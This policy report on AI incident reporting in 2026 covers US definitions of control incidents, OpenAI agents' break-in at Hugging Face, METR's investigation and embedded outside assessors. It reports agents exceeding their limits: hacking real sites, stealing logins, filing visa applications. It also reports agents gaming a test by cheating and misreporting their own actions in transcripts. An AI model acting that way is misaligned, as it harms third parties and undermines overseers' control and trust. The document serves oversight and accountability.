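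With no general duty to report, each company decides when to do so. Fischer and Presta recount that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics website, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to disclose publicly that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

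The White House has relied on promises and pressure instead of legislation. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its signatories accept four layers of controls and audits. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

"Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's term for AI. Elsewhere, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, so an American document about "SI incidents" can sound more dramatic than it is. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes a cable that extends the term to the department's emails, speeches, websites and job titles but leaves legal language and historical records unchanged. Anyone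 searching for federal policy on AI incidents now has to try both terms.

In early October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that failed to load, it found the real one. The Super Intelligence Force, the White House's new AI task force, then demanded that developers disclose incidents immediately and quickly remedy any harm. Its leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but didn't specify a penalty (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

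At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of a system through which developers would warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Stan reports that, according to the White House, the meeting didn't discuss new laws or rules.

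### Control incidents and near misses

The next day, the federal government's standards institute (NIST), electronic intelligence agency (NSA) and cybersecurity agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). This voluntary guidance recommends that developers keep tamper-resistant logs and write after-action reports, and defines what counts as an incident. Three of its ten practices concern reporting: coordinating with those affected by an incident, notifying the government, and sharing information publicly.

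The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed, and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards can be implicit, but they must be intended to limit the task or keep humans in charge. An agent that looks for a password because it would help finish the task causes a control incident, whereas a malicious web page that tricks an agent into leaking the password is primarily a conventional attack. Hoefer explains that an AI system or other computer is the target of a cybersecurity incident, while the AI is the source of a control incident.

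A control near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one. If an agent found an open route out of its test environment and an engineer stopped it before it used the route, the event would plausibly qualify.

Applied to the same events, the federal definition gives much clearer answers than the state one:

| Event | Control incident? | Critical safety incident? |
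|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Doubtful |
| Anthropic's model files real visa applications | Very likely | Almost certainly not |
| An engineer stops an agent that is about to leave its test environment | Near miss | No, unless it used deception that shows catastrophic risk |
| A thief steals a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No | No |
| A scribe writes 10 mg instead of 1.0 mg | No | No |

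An investigator can usually establish whether an agent crossed a boundary by comparing its logs with its instructions, without a theory of deception or an estimate of how likely a catastrophe has become. The word "significant" still leaves some room for argument. The larger weakness is that the practices are voluntary, so no company has to follow the clearest definition in American policy.

More guidance may come. NIST held a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants from government, industry and universities. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists future work, including sharing information about incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. It covers harm from malfunctions as well as attacks, so it could apply to more ordinary failures than the October document does.

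### The November offer

The administration's tone changed in November. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) reports that officials at a 12 November meeting discussed how operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, might report attacks and security flaws without fear of legal consequences. Michael also described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents.

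Accounts differ on which companies would get relief under the task force's proposal. The Chinese financial news site 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026) cites an anonymous official who said the task force wanted agencies to limit enforcement for 12 months or more so that AI companies would report serious incidents. The official also said the existing thresholds for regulatory action might be out of date and could discourage companies from sharing important information. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the proposal as relief for companies hit by AI-driven cyberattacks. In its summary, agencies would give at least 12 months of flexibility to companies that voluntarily report flaws and incidents in good faith.

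Under the second version, a bank hacked by an AI agent could report the attack with less fear of a penalty for weak security. Under the first, the agent's developer could benefit too. Reuters' account fits the second version better because it links the legal protection to infrastructure operators and treats developers' reporting standards separately. An agency could still apply the same leniency to both operators and developers.

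Either way, it's a recommendation to agencies and not yet a legal promise. Federal leniency also wouldn't stop Alabama's investigation of OpenAI or prevent a victim from suing. The waiver that American pilots get for reporting is more dependable because the FAA has published its conditions, which a pilot can check before filing a report. A developer's lawyer would want to know at least whether late reports qualify, whether the flexibility covers the incident itself or only the failure to report it sooner, and what happens to the information after 12 months.

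The offer seems to conflict with the October warning, and 金融界 calls it a reversal. The two could work together, since a company is more likely to report if staying silent is risky and reporting does it little harm. But that requires a real penalty for staying silent, which the task force has threatened but not created.

### How low should the bar be?

A narrow trigger keeps the number of reports low enough for officials to read them closely, which NASA and the FDA have both at times failed to do. It also spares engineers from writing to the government while they are still trying to contain a problem. Developers see minor misbehaviour constantly. Arnold and Llerena note that METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, had earlier found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If a developer ran a million agent tasks a month and one in a thousand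 involved an uninstructed step, a rule that covered every such step would produce 1,000 reports a month from that company alone.

The need to keep reports secret is another reason for caution about broadening the duty to report. A report about an agent that escaped may describe a security flaw that other companies haven't fixed, and a government office that stores hundreds of such reports would attract hackers. Companies also worry that plaintiffs could use the reports against them, and a broader duty would produce more reports.

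A broad reporting requirement would tell governments about events they might otherwise miss. Arnold and Llerena point out that officials will hear about 50 deaths without a reporting law, but are much less likely to hear about an agent that nearly escaped, or about a model in internal use that is more capable and less restricted than anything on sale. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between internal and public models to grow, especially as developers use AI to speed up their own research. They would have companies report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security. They also note that under a voluntary system, companies that report face more scrutiny than those that don't.

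Receiving too many reports is an easier problem to fix than never hearing about an event. A legislature can limit the number of reports with a word such as "significant", accept minor events in batches, or ask for a short notice first and the details later, but officials can't ask follow-up questions about an event they don't know happened. Arnold and Llerena argue that a light duty can cover many kinds of event, with detailed disclosure reserved for the worst. The state laws set a very high threshold for reporting and require only a very short report, so officials receive few reports and learn little from each one.

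Even the broad version is limited to dangerous abilities and loss of control. A scribe that drops decimal points shows neither, so its vendor could know of forty wrong doses and still have nothing to report under such a rule, unless lawmakers also required reports of ordinary harm to users.

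## Who examined the records after the AI incidents of 2026?

In 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all disclosed that models in training or testing had acted on real websites and organisations. The affected organisations could examine their own systems, but usually only the developer had a full record of what the model had been asked to do and what it did instead. As far as is publicly known, outsiders have closely studied a developer's records in only one of these cases, the July break-in at Hugging Face.

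### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

During an OpenAI test of hacking ability, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began cooperating, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face to help them cheat. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives a timeline that includes several warnings its staff saw beforehand:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
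| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the hacking test, and on-call staff advise that they needn't stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have compromised an internal service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity inside its own network |
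| 20 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face reports that it cut off access on 13 July, six days before OpenAI detected the activity. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in when OpenAI told it where the attack had come from. OpenAI told both Hugging Face and the public within two days of making the connection.

OpenAI was much slower to understand its own warnings. Staff saw parts of the problem in May, June and early July, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know in early July that the agents had set up a message board, or why their communication mattered. The company concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. All the relevant logs were inside one company, but they didn't reach the people who could have stopped the test in time.

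OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate its key findings. It also let researchers from the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research read the agents' records and publish their own account.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was on contract to METR. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July. After they raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for two days each time.

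OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were close to ones METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the design of the hacking test had contributed.

| | What the researchers could examine or publish | What they couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Dates** | 26 June to 13 July | Warning signs in May, and the agents' later compromise of more of OpenAI's own systems |
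| **Questions** | The models, their instructions, actions and reasoning, any concealment or cooperation, and the role of the test | Safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's response, and how the behaviour arose in training |
| **Records** | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files | Data taken directly from OpenAI's systems, though they could request more |
| **Models** | GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered about 5% of the agents | The internal research model that powered the other 95% or so |
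| **Publication** | Their conclusions, and the general scope and terms of the work | More than 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, or any other non-public information that OpenAI redacted |

METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. Its researchers also spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers.

The return visits gave the researchers much better evidence. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That sample could show how the attackers behaved, but it couldn't reliably show how many agents knew about the attack and stayed out of it. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, from agents that had used the main message board. The researchers then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each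 one to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, they would have had less than a quarter of the transcripts.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), too much for three people to read. The researchers gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, which produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. It tended to accept the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, it didn't make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. In another, it missed a large amount of data, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. They found no evidence that the model had lied to them but couldn't rule it out. Using a competitor's model would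 have avoided this conflict of interest, but OpenAI would presumably have been reluctant to let a competitor process its transcripts.

METR also estimates that more than 7% of the transcripts contained entries that misreported what the agent had done. The cases it found were small and obvious, but it couldn't rule out more serious ones. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity. Anyone investigating an AI agent therefore needs a second source to check the transcripts against, such as the victim's server records.

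The researchers couldn't re-run the event with the model mainly responsible for it, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody could test how often the model would behave this way in the same situation.

Even so, the investigation produced a fuller explanation of what went wrong. METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. In response to the question OpenAI had added, METR also found that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be hacked in the intended way. OpenAI had an interest in this question because the answer shifts some of the attention from its model to the test, but other developers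 can also use the finding to check their own tests for impossible tasks.

### Was METR right to accept the terms?

OpenAI set the limits of an investigation into its own failure and could remove evidence from the published result, which is more control than an air-accident investigator would give an airline.

The choice of questions was probably a bigger limitation than the redactions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, and gives the example of how a company responds to worrying behaviour. METR's terms excluded that subject, so its report can't explain why on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June. OpenAI covers the decision in its technical report, but METR didn't see that report before publication and had no remit to check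 it.

The redactions seem to have been fairly limited. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and METR had to paraphrase some of the material for the public version. According to the statement on the front page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions except where marked. One of the marked gaps concerns how OpenAI trained and used the research model. Other developers trying to avoid producing a similar model would want that information.

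METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and it knew that its report might discourage them from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. It says this pressure affected its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. It also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but it stands by its substantive conclusions.

METR accepted the arrangement because it wanted independent researchers involved early and wanted companies to have fewer reasons to keep such incidents to themselves. It praises OpenAI for answering questions and supplying more data on request, and calls the exercise "an excellent precedent for independent third-party investigation of misalignment incidents". (Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.)

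METR had no legal right to see the transcripts, so if it had refused the terms, the public might have had only OpenAI's account. The review set a good precedent for access to data, since few companies would show outsiders more than a thousand unredacted records of an embarrassing failure within weeks. It set a much worse precedent for scope, because it let OpenAI exclude its own conduct from the review. Alabama's subpoena and the EU's inquiry could cover some of what METR had to leave out, since neither depends on OpenAI's consent.

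### Australia, Google and Anthropic

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reviewed its old training runs and found that its models had also accessed four Australian government websites without permission in June. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the most serious case. OpenAI had asked an internal test model how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in Victoria. When the model couldn't find the figure, it broke into a Medicare statistics service and took internal files and login details.

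OpenAI held the logs of these runs, and it says its models took no records about individual patients or crimes. It apologized and promised to set up a taskforce of local experts who don't work for the company. The taskforce is due to propose better rules for reporting such cases before the end of 2026, which is a different job from examining the logs. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, was due to answer a parliamentary committee's questions on 6 October.

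The table compares the dates in these cases with those for Hugging Face and for the false tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police:

| Organisation affected | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When the developer told it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | 20 July |
| Services Australia (Medicare statistics) | June | Mid-August | 10 September |
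| Victorian Department of Health | June | Mid-August | 10 September |
| New South Wales crime statistics bureau | June | Mid-August | 18 September |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | June | Mid-August | 24 September |
| Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October |

Outside the Hugging Face case, the developers took roughly two months to notice what had happened, longer than they then took to tell anyone. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident would shorten only the delay in telling others. For developers to notice incidents sooner, somebody has to check the logs during training and testing runs or soon after.

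The police had the false tip from July, and the State Department received the visa applications from Anthropic's other test. But a tip or an application doesn't necessarily show that an AI model wrote it. Anthropic had the records that connected both events to its models, and the public knows about the events mainly from Anthropic's disclosures. Outsiders can't tell from these disclosures how many other test runs Anthropic checked, or how thoroughly.

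In Google's case, the outside laboratory testing Gemini may have had its own record of how the model hacked three companies. A second record would, in principle, make independent checking easier, because Google wouldn't be the only source. But when two organisations each hold part of the evidence, each may assume that the other will warn the victims. Google's late public disclosure doesn't show when the three companies learned of the hacks or who told them.

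### The four outside assessors

Details of the Hugging Face attack led to calls for more regular outside scrutiny. Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had published its principles for such work. The principles included giving OpenAI time to fix problems before assessors made them public.

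On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, which it listed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Embedded assessors work inside the company temporarily, using its equipment and some of its internal records.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access |
|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and saved versions from training, training data, test results, monitoring records and staff |
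| **Goodfire** | How models work internally, to help monitor and debug training | Model internals |
| **METR** | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own checks missed | Saved versions of the model, transcripts from training and testing, and monitoring records |
| **Transluce** | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models with their written reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |

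(In reinforcement learning, a model tries many tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score.)

METR's assessment comes closest to a search for unreported incidents. OpenAI found the Australian intrusions in old training runs, so an outsider searching a newer run for misbehaviour might find something similar before the victim does. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

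Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, sets out the terms of its assessment in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It will have six weeks from early December. Transluce isn't taking payment, but OpenAI pays for the computing. OpenAI must also approve each member of the team and decides whether to grant any requests for more access. The final report will list what Transluce asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected the conclusions.

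Transluce controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is serious because one of those models was responsible for most of the Hugging Face attack. METR published what it learned about that model in August, but Transluce could not have done the same under its agreement.

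OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted findings. If Transluce objects to a redaction or a refusal of access, it can raise the matter with its contact at OpenAI and then with the company's executives and the committee, or it can complain to the committee directly. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit side of OpenAI, although Transluce describes it as independent. Transluce can therefore appeal to a body above OpenAI's executives, but not to anyone outside OpenAI's governance.

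Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work at OpenAI for four months. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. This rule has a reasonable basis, since one engineer's casual remark may be wrong and shouldn't become the company's official position. But it also gives OpenAI a say over the kind of evidence most likely to embarrass the company. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

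### Less than employees get

The agreements fall well short of the access Altman promised in September. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

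Von Arx argues that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. The events before the Hugging Face attack support this, because staff had noticed warning signs in May and June. An assessor who could talk to them freely might have heard about those signs long before finding the right transcript.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, described the access as deep and said it included some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use. OpenAI has reason to be cautious, because its internal messages could contain customers' information, unreleased research and unfixed security flaws. These risks are a better reason to require confidentiality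 from assessors than to limit which employees they can interview.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI chose credible assessors without being forced to, but he agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its promises under the White House accord on AI safety, without mentioning the September pledge. He thinks the programme may well satisfy the accord.

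In early December, Apollo said that even the announced access was shrinking. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Apollo had already said the original terms didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

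Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He said OpenAI was disappointed that Apollo was trying to influence the decision while the two sides were still negotiating.

The word "initial" could explain part of the disagreement, because OpenAI had always described Apollo's work as having two stages. But OpenAI promised in its announcement that the first stage would include access to "selected public and unreleased models", which is hard to reconcile with access to part of one model's training. One of the four claims Apollo agreed to assess is that models have not tried to undermine their developers' controls during internal use, and training records from a single model can't establish that. In a memo quoted by Faisal, Nightingale also judged the access insufficient to assess the claims.

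Negotiations were still under way on 5 December. Apollo's agreement allows it to say publicly what it couldn't examine, whatever access it ends up with.

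## Which arrangements would let others learn from AI failures?

OpenAI's outside assessors can examine only what the company agrees to show them, and their work doesn't cover everyday failures such as a wrong dose in a clinic note. Researchers, think tanks and insurers have proposed more permanent arrangements. Wei and Heim offer a way to compare them. They studied incident reporting in nine American industries (nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care) and broke the design of a reporting system down into seven choices:

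| Choice | Options | What the nine industries suggest |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | Learning from failures, or holding someone responsible | Few systems do both, because the two goals often call for opposite designs |
| **Who reports, and to whom** | Users, victims, outsiders, employees, companies, governments | Several channels find more incidents than one |
| **Type of incident** | Safety, security or rights | Most systems don't take both safety and rights incidents |
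| **How far the event went** | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Near misses far outnumber harmful events |
| **Obligation** | Mandatory or voluntary | Mandates usually cover severe harm, and voluntary channels can cover the rest |
| **Reporter's identity** | Open, confidential or anonymous | Fear of reprisal keeps people quiet, but anonymous reports are hard to follow up |
| **What happens next** | Sharing, publication, an audit or regulatory action | Reports teach little unless somebody investigates and makes repairs |

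A model that drops decimal points is a hazard, and a hospital that uses it to record doses creates a hazardous situation. If a pharmacist catches a dose wrongly recorded as 10 mg, the event is a near miss, but if the patient takes that dose and bleeds, it is a harm event.

### Near misses, regulators and follow-up

Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. A system that records only harmful events therefore misses most of the evidence. Near-miss reporting is usually voluntary in the nine industries, and safety researchers agree that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system of this kind for AI.

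Regulators usually run mandatory reporting systems, while agencies without the power to punish tend to run those meant for learning. But companies may not join even when a neutral agency runs the system. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for American railways, modelled on its system for pilots. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. AI developers may behave more like the railways than the airlines, because they compete intensely, guard technical details and have almost no unions to help run a programme.

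Reporting mandates can change what companies do as well as what they disclose. Wei and Heim cite Kesari's (2023) finding that complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13%. If an AI reporting law had a similar gap, companies would probably use it to avoid reporting failures.

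A reporting system also needs a way to get complaints to the model's developer, because people often complain to someone else. In a European Commission poll, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency only 10%. Similarly, a doctor who sees an AI model suggest a wrong dose will most likely tell the hospital or the vendor. The system also needs to avoid the fragmentation of American cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies had at least 45 reporting requirements in 2023. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is simpler, because people report an oil spill or a railway accident to one place and the centre sends the report to the right agency.

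### Public reports and a federal hub

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. In the warfarin case, the vendor might have to report the patient's injury, a doctor could volunteer an error caught in time, and the patient's family could use a public form. One national authority would set the minimum information for every report, and agencies for health, transport and other sectors could add their own questions. CSET wants this common minimum partly because voluntary reporting in health care had missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. An independent board would investigate the most significant incidents.

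In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) propose a purely voluntary federal hub, probably run by NIST, the standards institute, because it works with companies without regulating them. Its reporting form would accept as much detail as possible but require very little. Contributors could choose to reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. Those who let the hub share a redacted version of their report could get earlier or fuller access to other contributors' reports, which would give companies a reason to write reports as well as read them. In *Policy Recommendations*, Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that Congress should create and fund the hub by law, so that people can rely on it lasting. Without that security, the hub could come close to shutting down, as the public catalogue of software flaws did before its last-minute rescue in 2025.

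A confidential hub could weaken accountability. A vendor might report forty wrong doses to the hub, tell the patients nothing and claim credit for being responsible. The best safeguard is to run the hub alongside a mandatory reporting system and ensure that a confidential report never hides the underlying facts. Patients could still demand the transcripts, and the vendor would still have to report serious injuries to a regulator.

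Another problem with the hub is that a company's lawyer would probably advise against writing to it candidly, because the report might reach a prosecutor. Croxton and colleagues suggest that the hub's staff might pass incidents to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, while taking unspecified steps to limit retribution. The aviation regulator made a much firmer promise, never to ask NASA for pilots' reports.

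Both plans could also collect more reports than anyone can use. The Frontier Model Forum warns that setting up a way to receive reports doesn't provide the capacity to act on them. The FDA's hidden spreadsheets of device failures are an example. A rough calculation suggests that handling the reports would be affordable, though. Suppose a national body receives 10,000 reports a month and spends half an hour sorting each one. At 160 working hours a month per person, that takes about 31 people. Investigating 20 cases a month in depth, at 200 hours each, takes another 25. At $200,000 a year each, these 56 people would cost about $11 million a year, near the bottom of the $10–25 million a year that Croxton and colleagues estimate for their hub.

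A government could also start smaller. Shaffer Shane, of Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience, recommended in 2024 that the UK's technology department build up staff to investigate and respond to incidents, perhaps with a pilot database to cover the most urgent gap first.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, concentrates on the most capable models. (GovAI is a research organisation, separate from the GovAI Coalition of American local governments.) Kara points out that California officials said the Hugging Face break-in didn't meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. The table applies each recommendation to that case:

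| GovAI's recommendation | What it might have changed |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | OpenAI might have had to report the warning signs its staff saw in May and June |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | OpenAI would have had less room to argue that an internal test was exempt |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious events | Investigators could have examined OpenAI's response, which METR's terms excluded |
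| Make it easier to trace an agent to its operator | Hugging Face might have identified the source of the attack without waiting for OpenAI |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | METR might have received complete transcripts |
| Try out a safe harbour for candid, early reports | OpenAI would have risked less by reporting before it understood the whole event |
| Require repairs, check them and share the lessons | Officials would have followed up the repairs, and other developers would have received the findings routinely |

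The recommendation on near misses is the most disputed. The Frontier Model Forum argues that broad definitions produce so many reports that officials miss the important ones, and that vague definitions lead companies to report different things. It would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute makes a related argument for focusing on critical incidents that involve specific capabilities. The objection is strongest against proposals such as *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), which suggests a reporting trigger as broad as "any unwanted harm to legal rights".

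Grouping incidents by cause could reduce the number of reports. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points to EU rules for the financial industry, which add together related technology incidents that share a root cause. Under a similar rule, a vendor that traced forty wrong doses to one fault would file one report with a count of forty. The vendor couldn't group cases this way until somebody knew the cause, so it would need to send the early ones in batches.

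The right obligation also depends on the failure. A short mandatory report makes sense when an agent nearly escapes a test environment, since only the developer would know about it. Wrong doses that pharmacists catch are far more common, and people would probably learn more from voluntary reports and regular samples than from a legal duty to report each one. In the Bloomberg Government article, Caroline Jeanmarie of The Future Society makes a similar distinction, with mandatory reports for events such as deaths and voluntary ones for near misses and operational failures. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal think tank, thinks voluntary reports from AI companies have already proved insufficient and wants mandatory ones with a power to investigate.

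The safe harbour, a legal promise not to punish someone who reports in good faith, is meant to address the fear of lawsuits that Thierer raises. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't order the reports' disclosure. Respondents may overstate what they would do, which is a reason to begin with a trial, as Kara recommends. The trial would have to define the protection narrowly enough that an injured patient could still obtain the logs and claim compensation. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* suggests a more modest option, in which regulators give "good faith" credit to companies that disclose near misses. That wouldn't limit patients' claims, but it wouldn't stop a plaintiff from using the report either.

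Keeping data longer creates a different danger, because somebody could steal or misuse the logs. De-identification doesn't fully solve this, as Sidhu and colleagues note. A law could limit the risk by requiring whoever holds the logs to keep them encrypted where they already are, let investigators inspect them there, and delete them after a fixed period unless somebody reports a problem. People other than investigators often don't need the original conversation, because an invented one that triggers the same fault is enough.

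Congress has considered parts of this agenda. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers of certain models seven days to report an incident to the Commerce Department, according to the Ukrainian news site Internetua (*У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої*, 2026). The bill would cover attempts to evade control or resist shutdown, with fines of up to $2 million. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor, including one with incident reporting and outside audits. In November, lawmakers from both parties proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, 2026). Such a board could restore some of what the US lost when it dismissed the Cyber Safety Review Board. But at a House hearing on 2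 December, some members suggested that existing law might be enough (White, *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*).

### Outside researchers

People who don't work for an AI company can find failures before anyone gets hurt. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes three changes to help them. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Companies would accept reports about all kinds of flaws, not only security holes, and promise not to take legal action against researchers who followed the rules. A shared service would send each report to every company the flaw might affect. FLARE-AI, which Longpre helped create, is an early attempt at such a service.

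Suppose a researcher writes 5,000 imaginary consultations and runs them through an AI scribe to look for dropped decimal points. Some companies' terms forbid automated collection of outputs, so the researcher could lose access or face a legal threat. Under the proposal, the company would waive that rule for good-faith tests. The researcher would report the fault privately, include the text that triggers it, and give the company time to fix it before publishing.

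A company might worry that thieves or publicity-seekers would claim the same protection, or that it would receive thousands of trivial reports. The rules of conduct would exclude anyone who takes real patients' data or demands money. A standard form with a working example would remove much of the burden of trivial reports, because an engineer could quickly check whether the fault is real. One company's protection wouldn't bind another company or a prosecutor, which is a reason to put it in law. Outside tests also can't show what happened to patients or how an unreleased model behaves inside the developer's company.

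### Pooling through insurers

When an AI failure leads to a claim, an insurer may learn about it even if nobody tells a regulator. Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared incident database that combines public information with private customer data in one format. They also suggest that insurers encourage or require a structured technical report before settling a major claim. Insurers can demand this report without a new law because they control the payment.

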